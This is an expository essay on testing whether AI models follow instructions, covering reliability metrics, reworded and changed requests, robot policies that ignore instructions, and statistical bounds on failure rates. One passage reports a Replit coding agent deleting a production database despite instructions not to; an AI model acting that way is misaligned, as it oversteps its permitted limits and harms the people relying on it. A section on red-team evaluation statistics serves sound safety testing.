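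Both measures rank the two example systems in the wrong order. Suppose a tester pairs a French letter with a request for a French reply and words the request in ten ways. The heeding system takes its language from the request but slips 5% of the time, so it passes all ten with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The habit system copies the language of the letter, so it always passes all ten. Repeating one prompt ten times gives the same probabilities.

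If the tester does this for all 10,000 conversations in the earlier example, the habit system passes the 98% in which the letter and the request match, and the heeding system passes 60%. Requiring consistency increases the habit system's lead from three points on single attempts to 38 points, because it penalizes random errors and has no effect on a habit.

The result reverses if one of the ten versions keeps the request for French but uses an English letter, because the habit system then scores 0 on the case while the heeding system still has a 60% chance of passing. But the tester has to suspect that the letter's language affects the output, and a program that only rewords requests will never change the letter.

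The usual procedure for reliable@k takes the highest-weighted token each time, so it would also miss the heeding system's slips if they came only from sampling.

### Agents in disturbed surroundings

A request's surroundings include the standing instructions that a company writes for its assistant. When Dong and colleagues put invented personas there, some lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and the same persona could hurt one model's performance but barely affect another's. Adding an instruction to follow instructions well did not help.

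An AI agent has more surroundings to disturb, because it also depends on databases, websites and other tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure how reliable agents are. Its *consistency* measures compare repeated runs of the same task, and its *robustness* measures compare normal runs with disturbed ones. All of these measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

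| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | Whether a task always succeeds or always fails |
| Trajectory consistency | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs | Whether the agent takes similar actions, and in a similar order |
| Resource consistency | exp(−average of σ/μ), where μ is the mean use of a resource and σ its standard deviation | Whether cost and time stay steady |
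| Robustness | The smaller of 1 and (accuracy when disturbed ÷ normal accuracy) | Whether accuracy holds up after tool faults, changes of format or rewording |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 when half the runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues wanted the measure to be independent of the agent's capability, since an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. But this also lets a system score well by acting out of habit. The habit system scores 1 even if the test includes letters that clash with the request, because it fails on those every time. The heeding system scores (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81.

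They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that need web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. The agents attempted each task five times with the original instructions, and again with five rewordings of them. In other runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing, or the tools returned the same information in a different form. For example, a flight's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and appear under a different label.

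These tool faults are a fair test of adherence because an agent whose flight search times out still has the request and can try again. A network fault that stops the request from arriving would not be a fair test.

Most models handled tool faults and format changes well. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models, although the latest ones generally did somewhat better. Several models lost much more accuracy from rewording on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on an open question it can lead the agent to run a different web search.

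Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though Rabanser and colleagues set sampling randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it. Small differences in how servers do arithmetic still changed results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. Over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little.

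Rabanser and colleagues also think that such tests could have revealed real failures in advance. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They say that rewording the ban would have shown whether the agent would reliably follow it. That would have worked only if some of the test tasks gave the agent a reason to delete something. On any other task, the agent would have obeyed every wording of the ban, even if the ban had no influence on it.

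GPT-4o wrote their rewordings, and the only automatic check they describe is a filter that removed formatting and discarded anything shorter than ten characters. One of their examples shows why a stricter check is useful. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which supplies the answers to the first two steps. If an agent failed the original and passed this version, that would not show sensitivity to wording, because the second question is easier.

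### What a ratio of averages leaves out

The robustness formula compares two average accuracies, so it can miss changes in individual cases. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and on 80 with new wording. Its robustness score is 80 ÷ 80 = 1, even if 20 of the original successes became failures and all 20 original failures became successes. Rewording would then have reversed the outcome of 40 tasks. The score is also capped at 1, so an agent that improved to 90 successes would get the same score, however many of its earlier successes had become failures.

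In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested language models with 12 prompt formats. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 90% accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the formats. But when people marked its answers to 50 of these questions by hand, they found 7 questions that it answered correctly in some formats and incorrectly in others. On a harder set of science questions, the same was true of 24 out of 50.

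The steady average may be enough for someone comparing models. But adherence concerns the individual case, and a user whose phrasing happens to fail isn't helped when someone else's works unexpectedly well. Reliable@k is a better measure for her because a model earns credit only if it succeeds on all k versions of a request.

### Whether the scoring is at fault

Based on their experiment, Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier researchers reported came from the scoring, not the models. Those researchers often used a rigid program that searched the response for an expected pattern, or compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers without reading a response. A model could then give the right answer in an unexpected form and get no credit.

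The evidence comes from seven models and six benchmarks. With the rigid scoring method, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the format. Almost all of this variation disappeared when another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The ranking of the four open-source models also became stable, with the average correlation between formats rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Human markers largely agreed with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, a well-designed program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so the instability did not come from using a program to score answers.

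This is good evidence about questions with a correct answer, where the form of the answer hardly matters, but instructions are often about form. If a user asks for a single letter and gets a paragraph that names the right option, a grader that checks only meaning will accept it, even though the model has not done what she asked. Some of what counts as a scoring artefact in a quiz can therefore be a real failure to follow an instruction.

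In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a requirement that can be scored with little room for error. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for short answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and counted the words with a program. They used 100 tasks and collected three responses to each wording. The table shows how often the eleven models not made by Google complied with some of the wordings, where N is the required number of words.

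| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

Human readers agreed closely on what the wordings asked for. The responses to the last wording missed the target by about three words on average, compared with 0.7 for the first, so the program wasn't merely rejecting good answers on a technicality. (It did count headings and other additions as words, but so would a user who had to fit the text into a form.)

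Negative phrasing explains only part of the effect, as the second row suggests. In a further test of nine of the models, compliance was 54.9% with the plain instruction, 36.7% with a positive sentence that put the number at the end, and 33.8% with the "avoid" wording. The models' rankings also changed, with Claude Opus 4.8 first on the plain instruction and fifth on "Use no word count except N". These results may understate what the models can do, since Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, and Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually made models more reliable across versions of a request.

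Replacing programs with AI judges would not solve the problem, because judges also make mistakes about instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested 22 judges on ranking responses by how well they followed instructions. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a correlation of 0.609 with the correct ranking, while people reached 0.755. The judges were weakest at noticing broken requirements. Where a program can check a requirement exactly, it seems better to use the program and check its code carefully. Dong and colleagues had to repair an IFEval program that could count only letters, although a prompt required the symbol "#".

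The artefact view therefore seems right about many of the large swings in older question-answering tests, but it does not explain the results on exact instructions. Even in Hua and colleagues' experiment, human markers found that the format changed the verdict on 27% of the questions they checked across six benchmarks.

### Single tries and consistent success in current models

The most recent evidence combines repeated draws with varied prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four. Within a family the task stays the same, but names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture may change, and the correct answer may change with them. Success across a family is therefore closer to method safety than to adherence.

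Kelly and colleagues took six responses to each prompt and calculated pass^4 from the number of correct ones, c, as the chance that four responses picked from the six would all be right:

pass^4 = [c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] ÷ [6 × 5 × 4 × 3]

A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is only 120 ÷ 360, or 33%. For a whole family, they multiplied the four prompts' results together, which gives the chance that all 16 responses are right. They tested 18 models, and six of them show the range:

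| Model | Single try | Four tries at one prompt | Four tries at all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops only 0.3 points when it has to answer the same prompt correctly four times, and another 5.1 points when it has to do so for all four prompts in a family. Most of its failures occur on particular prompts and recur on nearly every attempt, so a tester would learn very little about its remaining faults by repeating one prompt. The heeding system's errors, by contrast, depend only on the random draw.

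Passing three versions of a task is weaker evidence that a model will pass the fourth than their similarity suggests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed all four prompts in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures within a family were independent. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had exactly one troublesome prompt, and different models often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though the reviewers had found nothing ambiguous in it.

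The absolute figures don't show how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one earlier model had made a mistake. The figures also don't show that people would be more consistent. Individual human testers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original prompts right on a single try, but they weren't asked to repeat the tasks or solve the variants.

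Many of the failures also have little to do with instructions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and a model that miscounts mugs has still attempted the task the user set. But in about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the prompt had changed a crucial detail. Solving the well-known version resembles the habit system's mistake. A model that always gives the textbook answer will pass every rewording of the textbook puzzle, and it fails here only because the prompt changes the puzzle itself.

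## Tests that change the request

A *request-changing test* changes only the instruction. The tester pastes in the landlord's French letter and types "Answer in French". Then, in a new conversation, she pastes in the same letter and types "Answer in English". If the assistant takes its language from the request, the second reply should be in English. The habit system, which copies the language of the letter, writes in French both times.

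The second run tests sensitivity almost directly, because it creates the situation the condition describes: the same letter without the request for French. It also tests part of method safety, since the assistant must carry out the new request, not just stop following the old one. When run on many different letters and requests, such tests come close to testing the tracking condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for weapons and vehicles.

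The new request must be one the assistant is able and allowed to follow. If the assistant can't write in Catalan, or the company has told it not to, its failure to do so doesn't show that it ignores users. The new request must also be incompatible with the original. "Keep it short" wouldn't work as the alternative to "Answer in French", because a short answer in French would satisfy both.

The results also depend on how the replies are scored. Suppose the tester gives credit only if both replies to a letter are in the right language. The habit system never earns credit. A system that picks French or English at random earns it a quarter of the time, and the heeding system, which uses the wrong language in 5% of its replies, earns it 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. This reverses the order under reliable@k, where consistency across versions of one request raised the score. If the tester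 only averaged the individual replies, she couldn't tell the habit system from the random one, because both would score 50%.

### Directional tests and contrast sets

Researchers have used similar tests on language models for some years. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and several colleagues published a method called CheckList. It includes *invariance tests*, where a change to the text should not change the model's answer, and *directional tests*, where the answer should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, if someone adds an insult to a customer's message about an airline, a program that rates mood should not rate the message as happier.

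In the same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced *contrast sets*. They had experts make small edits to items in ten existing benchmarks, usually so that the correct answer changed. Under one of their measures, a model got credit only if it answered every item in a set correctly, the same rule as scoring the two letters together. Some models did much worse on the edited items than on the originals, which suggested they had learned features of the benchmark instead of the task.

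Most of these edits changed the material the model had to judge. To test whether a system follows instructions, the tester has to keep the material the same and change what she asks the system to do with it.

### Robots with blank or garbled instructions

Robots are useful for such tests because a simulator can restore exactly the same scene before each run. A robot *policy* is the program that turns camera images into movements, and in these experiments it also takes a typed instruction. Many researchers test policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

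The simplest way to change an instruction is to remove it. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) removed the instructions given to a policy called OpenVLA-OFT. The paper reports that the policy's success rate hardly changed on tasks that involve picking out an object and dropped significantly only on tasks with many steps. It concludes that the policy largely disregards language in practice. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that policies produced the same movements when their instructions were corrupted or replaced with meaningless text, and kept making grasping movements after the target had been swapped for an irrelevant item. Policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time fell to 0% in its altered setting. However, the benchmark also alters objects, starting positions and surroundings, so the 0% does not measure sensitivity to instructions.

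Whether a policy needs its instruction depends on how much the scene reveals about the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave unreadable instructions to a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the LIBERO tasks. In the object tasks, each target comes with its own set of other objects, so the scene reveals the task, and the policy succeeded 100% of the time. In another group, ten tasks with different goals share one scene, and success fell to 10%, the score a robot would get by always performing the same task. Another policy, π0.5, relied more on the instruction in the object tasks, where its success fell to between 62% and 72%.

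The 10% result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *LIBERO-Plus* that only the longer tasks suffered. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) support the newer result in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They gave policies the instruction for a different task in the same scene and found that all of OpenVLA-OFT's success in the ten-goal scene depended on having the right instruction. The policy seems to ignore instructions when it can succeed without them, rather than ignoring language in general.

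Blank instructions also have a drawback as a test, because a robot that does the usual task without being told anything breaks no instruction. To find out whether the robot follows instructions, the tester has to ask for a different task.

### Reassigning the target

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, with 48 simulated scenes for a two-armed robot, based on an existing training collection called RoboTwin 2.0. The policies had learned from the ordinary RoboTwin demonstrations and had seen none of the new scenes. In ten scenes, the robot has to pick one object from a group of two, three or four. The instruction identifies that object by colour, size or position, or by what it is not ("the block that is not red").

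For each starting arrangement, Li, Li and colleagues ran the policy once for every object it could pick. If there were red, green and blue blocks, they asked for red, restored the scene exactly, asked for green, restored it again and asked for blue. They recorded the first object that the robot moved by at least 5 cm. Their main score, *all-k correctness*, is

all-k correctness = (1/S) Σₛ (cₛ,₁ × cₛ,₂ × … × cₛ,ₖ),

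where S is the number of starting arrangements, k is the number of objects to choose from, and cₛ,ⱼ is 1 if the robot moved the right object first under instruction j in arrangement s, and 0 if it didn't. A single mistake makes the whole product zero, so a robot with a favourite object always scores zero.

For comparison, they calculated the score of a robot that ignores the instruction and picks an object at random on each run. In a scene with k objects, it would follow all k instructions with probability 1/kᵏ, which is 25% for two objects, 3.7% for three and 0.4% for four. Six scenes have two objects, three have three and one has four, so its average score would be about 16%.

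Each policy faced 100 starting arrangements. Ten policies together gave 1,000 cases, and they followed every instruction in 39 of them, or 3.9%.

| System | Followed every instruction | Moved the same object first every time |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 17% | 50% |
| StarVLA | 9% | 52% |
| π0.5 | 8% | 56% |
| The seven other policies | 0–2% | 64–90% |
| All ten policies | 3.9% | 68% |
| Random choice, ignoring the instruction | 16% | 33% |
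| Agent built on GPT-6 | 88% | 2% |

The policies did worse than random choice because they were strongly biased toward certain actions. In the scene with a smaller and a larger block, they moved the smaller block first in 89 of the 100 runs where they were told to, but moved the larger block first in only 8 of the 100 runs where they were told to do that.

These preferences also make ordinary success rates misleading. Across all twelve policies in the benchmark, including two left out of the main comparison, the robots succeeded in 77.0% of runs when told to pick the smaller block and in 1.2% when told to pick the block on a plate. Most of the success with the smaller block was probably lucky compliance rather than an understanding of size, since the instruction happened to name the object the robots preferred.

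### Other explanations for the failures

A score could also have been low because the requests were impossible, the new scenes disrupted the policies, or the robots lacked the skill to handle the objects. Li, Li and colleagues tested each explanation.

The GPT-6 agent followed every instruction in 44 of 50 arrangements, which shows that a system could work out which object each instruction meant and move it. Its results can't be compared fairly with those of the policies, because it used a different interface with tools and was tested on only half as many arrangements in each scene.

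To rule out the new scenes as the cause, Li, Li and colleagues changed only the request in the original training tasks. Two of these tasks involve a red, a green and a blue block. When asked to pick up the blue block, five of the six policies they could check never moved it first in 100 runs, and moved the red one first in 99. In a third task, with blocks of different sizes, eight policies moved the largest block first in only 1 of the 160 runs in which it was requested. In all three tasks, the robots tended to start with the block that is moved first in the demonstrations. The researchers had predicted the preference for the smallest block before they saw the results, which makes it more convincing that the policies follow the order in the demonstrations, although the smallest block may also be the easiest to grasp.

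Missing skills don't explain much of the failure either. Nine of the ten policies succeeded at least 70% of the time on at least nine of the ten training tasks linked to these scenes. When Li, Li and colleagues left out the six combinations of policy and scene where a linked skill was weak, the rate of following every instruction fell slightly, to 3.1%.

Another experiment combined the GPT-6 agent with a policy called DM0.5, which had never followed every instruction in any of the three scenes on its own. The agent chose the object and moved the robot's open gripper to it, and then DM0.5 took over. Together they followed every instruction in 7 of the ten arrangements in the first scene, 6 of ten in the second and 3 of ten in the third. DM0.5 could therefore often handle the right object once the agent had chosen it and moved the gripper there.

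These are strong controls, but the experiments can't tell whether a robot that took the wrong object had disregarded the instruction or failed to recognise which object it meant. They were also run only in simulation. Each block task in the training data has one fixed goal, so the policies had never needed the instruction to pick the right block. This resembles training an assistant only on French letters with requests for French replies. Such training doesn't always produce the habit, though. In the scene with three colours, LingBot-VA followed every instruction in all ten arrangements and π0.5 did so in six, after learning from the same demonstrations.

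### Changed behaviour that is still wrong

A system can be sensitive to one request and still fail to carry out another. An assistant that writes in French when asked for French, and in Italian when asked for English, is sensitive to the request for French but doesn't carry out the request for English.

Li, Li and colleagues found something similar when they compared their robots' first movements in runs that asked for the red block and runs that asked for the blue one. Because the policies involve some randomness, the researchers also measured how much the movement varied when they repeated a run. In nine of twelve policies, changing the colour word altered the movement roughly three or more times as much as repetition did. A tester might take this as evidence that those nine followed the instruction.

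They then swapped both the blocks and the colour word, so that the requested block was in the same place both times. A robot heading for the named block should have made the same movement in both runs. Only LingBot-VA fully did so, and π0.5 did so in part. For the other policies that reacted, the word "blue" changed the movement but didn't direct it to the blue block. Amplifying the instruction's influence inside DM0.5 didn't help, as the policy still failed to follow at least one instruction in each of the ten arrangements.

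In LIBERO's object tasks, the target was always in one of two positions during training. When the instruction named the object in the other target position, π0.5 and StarVLA went to it in 99% to 100% of runs. But when it named an object anywhere else, π0.5 moved that object first in only 49 of 400 runs, and StarVLA never did. In most of these runs (295 for π0.5 and 391 for StarVLA), the robot went to where the named object had been when it was the target in training. The policies had apparently learned to treat an object's name as the name of a place. A tester who used only the two familiar positions would have concluded that they followed instructions almost perfectly.

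Published scores don't always separate changed behaviour from correct behaviour. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) tested Nano Banana Pro, Google's image editor, on worksheets with the instruction printed at the top. One worksheet asks for a red dot wherever two lines cross. The researchers reworded this instruction, scrambled its words, replaced its key words so that it asked for a dot at the middle of each line, or asked the editor to mark the line instead of the crossing point. They made four worksheets for each kind of change in each of 11 tasks, which gave 44 results per kind.

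| Change to the instruction | Did the original task | Did something else | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new wording | 36 | – | 8 |
| Key words replaced | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Roles or order changed | 2 | 34 | 8 |

When the key words changed, the editor still did the original task in 12 of 44 cases (27%). For the 20 cases in the middle column, Sugiyama and colleagues recorded only that the editor did not do the original task, so the number of correct responses could be well below 20. The editor also changed 35 of the 44 worksheets with scrambled instructions, so an edit alone is poor evidence that it understood the text.

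The result was clearer in a test of 50 worksheets where the printed instruction asked for red ink and the user's typed prompt asked for blue. The editor added only blue every time. The score covered only the colour of the marks, not whether they were in the right place.

### Instructions that contradict a habit

Requests are hardest for a system with a habit when they ask for the opposite of what it usually does. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested such requests on five Qwen3.5 language models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model first did a task normally, then was asked to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

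Their *instruction-following failure rate* counts only the questions that a model got right under the normal instruction, so that weak models don't appear obedient merely because they are often wrong:

failure rate = (questions with the normal correct answer both times) ÷ (questions answered correctly the first time).

The table gives the failure rates on one set of questions of each kind, averaged over three wordings.

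| Model size | Choose a wrong answer (reading test) | Give the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models could clearly do the reading test, but when told to give a wrong answer, they nearly always gave the correct one. Larger models mostly did better, with exceptions such as the largest model on arithmetic.

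The sentiment results are the easiest to interpret because each text has only two possible labels, so a model that doesn't give the true label must give the opposite one. The arithmetic results are less clear. If the answer is 12 and the model replies 17, it hasn't doubled the answer, but the formula doesn't count this as a failure. The 2-billion model's 21.5% is also based on very few questions, since it originally solved only about 11 of the 180 problems. For multiple choice, picking one of four letters at random would give a failure rate of 25%. The 9-billion model's rate on the reading test was almost exactly that, so this figure alone doesn't show that the model understood the instruction.

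The wording of these requests also mattered. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A spread that large is possible only if the model almost always followed one wording and usually failed to follow another. Testing just one wording could therefore have made the model look either reliable or unreliable. Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and for two of the three tasks they took the answer from the model's first word or letter, so the model could not work out the usual answer before giving a different one.

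There is less evidence about the most capable models. Farajidizaji and Raina cite a 2025 study by Rudra Murthy and colleagues in which even large models failed to follow simple instructions to modify an answer. The GPT-6 agent's 88% is more recent and more encouraging, but picking up a blue block doesn't go against any obvious habit of that model. Familiar puzzles with a changed detail are a more relevant test, and some of the best models of late 2026 still get them wrong. Sugiyama and colleagues report one small example of an instruction overcoming a habit. They gave Nano Banana Pro Sudoku puzzles with no solution. When the worksheet told it to write "NONE" in such cases, it did so in all ten. Without that instruction, it filled in a digit in nine and left the other blank.

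### Training a system to ignore small changes

A good assistant has to treat "Answer in French" and "Please reply in French" as the same request, and "Answer in English" as a different one. Research on image classifiers suggests that training a model to ignore differences that don't matter can make it worse at noticing those that do.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that neural networks both react to changes that don't matter, such as faint noise in a picture, and fail to react to some that do. They constructed pictures that looked like quite different things, yet a network gave them all exactly the same probability for each of its 1,000 categories. They attributed this partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding some features that predict the right answer but not for using the rest.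 An assistant that learns to rely on the letter's language has the same fault.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how a common remedy for the first fault can make the second one worse. The remedy is to train the network to give the same answer for every input within some distance of a training example. Their argument can be adapted to requests. Suppose developers measure the distance between two requests by how many words they have to replace, add or remove to turn one into the other:

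| Request | Distance from "Answer in French" | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in English" | 1 | No |
| "Please reply in French" | 2 | Yes |

The developers train the assistant to respond the same way to every request within a distance r, but no value of r covers the polite rewording without also teaching the assistant to write in French when the user asks for English. If r is 2, the training covers the rewording but causes the French mistake. If r is 1, it causes the mistake and still doesn't cover the rewording. If r is 0, it avoids the mistake but doesn't help with rewordings.

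The argument applies only if at least one request with a different meaning is closer than one with the same meaning, and if training treats everything within the chosen distance alike. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that avoids the first problem is as hard as solving the original task, since anyone who had such a measure could classify a new input by finding the nearest labelled example. But developers could train the assistant on rewordings that people have checked instead of using a distance, and the argument would then not apply. The argument also doesn't show that an assistant trained with r = 0 must fail on rewordings, since the assistant may have learned to handle them in some other way.

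Tramèr and colleagues found the predicted effect in classifiers of handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test images under any change up to a certain size. The proof relied on the assumption that such changes never alter which digit an image shows. When one of the researchers altered 50 images by hand within the limit, the classifier agreed with human judges on only 12% of them. Networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse on such images, and all the specially trained networks did worse than an ordinary one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

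### Whether the same thing happens with language

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for this trade-off in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One automated attack swapped words for synonyms, which should not change the answer, and succeeded if the model changed a correct answer. Another replaced one word with its opposite, which usually should change the answer, and succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after different kinds of training.

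| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, opposites | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T, a milder defence against synonyms | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER, a stronger defence against synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Both kinds of change | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near neighbours during training, made the models much better at ignoring synonyms but worse at noticing opposites, a trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues had predicted. A2T, however, reduced the synonym failures with almost no effect on failures to notice opposites. When Chen and colleagues trained the models to treat synonyms as similar and opposites as different, both kinds of failure became less common than after ordinary training. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how developers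 train a model rather than on a general law about language.

These models classified sentences and didn't follow instructions. For instructions, the best evidence comes from Li, Tan and colleagues, who found the opposite. Rewording an instruction had lowered the success rate of OpenVLA, an earlier version of the policy in the LIBERO tests, from 85.6% to 47.6%. After they trained it further on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, rewording made almost no difference. A second copy, which had the same extra training with the original wording, still lost 32 percentage points when instructions were reworded. Giving the policy trained on reworded instructions the instruction for a different task reduced its success as much as before, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to pay less attention to language.

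This result makes sense if the trade-off comes from treating nearby requests alike. The language model that wrote the rewordings was told to keep every object, spatial relation and goal, so the extra training should not have taught the policy to confuse one task with another. However, one of the researchers checked 240 of the rewordings used in the tests and judged that 78 changed the task, although an AI judge had approved them all. Rewording lowered performance by a similar amount when the team counted only the rewordings that preserved the task. But developers who trained a system on a list with that many mistakes could teach it to ignore differences that matter to the user.

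## What test results show about untested situations

Tests that reword or change a request cover only some of the cases users will bring. Suppose a company draws 1,000 combinations of letter and request at random from its assistant's operating range, and the assistant complies every time. This result suggests that the assistant rarely fails on cases drawn the same way, but it doesn't show that the assistant never fails.

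### The rule of three

If the assistant fails in a share p of cases, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 30,000 failures, though the true rate may be much lower. The 95% means only that an assistant with a failure rate above 0.3% would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

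The number of test runs needed rises quickly as the bound on the failure rate gets lower. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure to bound the rate at one in a billion. The paper also considers programs with a proof that covers most cases. If the proof covers all but one case in a thousand, the tester can sample only from the remaining cases and needs about three million runs without a failure for the same bound. Nobody has such a proof for a language model's replies to letters, but one might exist for the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks payments above a fixed amount.

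Because the bound concerns a rate, it can't establish the strict version of method safety, which allows no failure anywhere in the neighbourhood. Suppose one letter in a thousand is longer than forty pages, and the assistant loses track of the request whenever it gets one that long. It has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, because that is the chance that the sample contains no long letters. A different assistant might have a 0.1% chance of failing on any given letter, whatever its length, and so the same 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The bound is the same for both assistants, though a firm that could send long letters to a human translator would want to know which one it had.

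### Why ten versions of a prompt are not ten tests

The rule of three assumes independent tests. If the 1,000 cases consist of 100 requests, each worded in ten ways, an assistant that can handle one wording of a request can probably handle the others, so the nine extra wordings add less information than nine new requests would.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives an effective sample size. For 1,000 cases in groups of ten, it works out as follows:

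| Correlation within a group | Design effect | Effective number of tests | Approximate bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3% |

Kaur warns that using the effective number in this way is only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. If every case passed, the tester also can't estimate the correlation from those results, because they are all the same. The estimate has to come from other tests in which some cases failed.

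Sampling one prompt repeatedly raises the same problem. Kaur cites the report Anthropic published with Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not report how many of these were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were. The published figure is therefore the number of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but a user would want to know how often responses are harmful.

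Drawing only one or two responses to a prompt, however, can miss failures that it causes only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% even with the model's randomness setting at zero, and finds that three or fewer samples were not enough to rule out failures. A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between new prompts, to cover more kinds of situation, and repeated draws, to learn more about each one.

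### Whether the tests resemble use

The bound also applies only to cases drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose the company tests the habit system, which copies the letter's language, in an office where letters and requests always match. The system could pass a million tests and still fail 32% of the time at the translation bureau described earlier. Kaur notes more generally that a clean record sets no limit on failures in use without some assumption connecting the tests to real use. All the failures might occur in situations that the tests rarely include but that make up most of real use.

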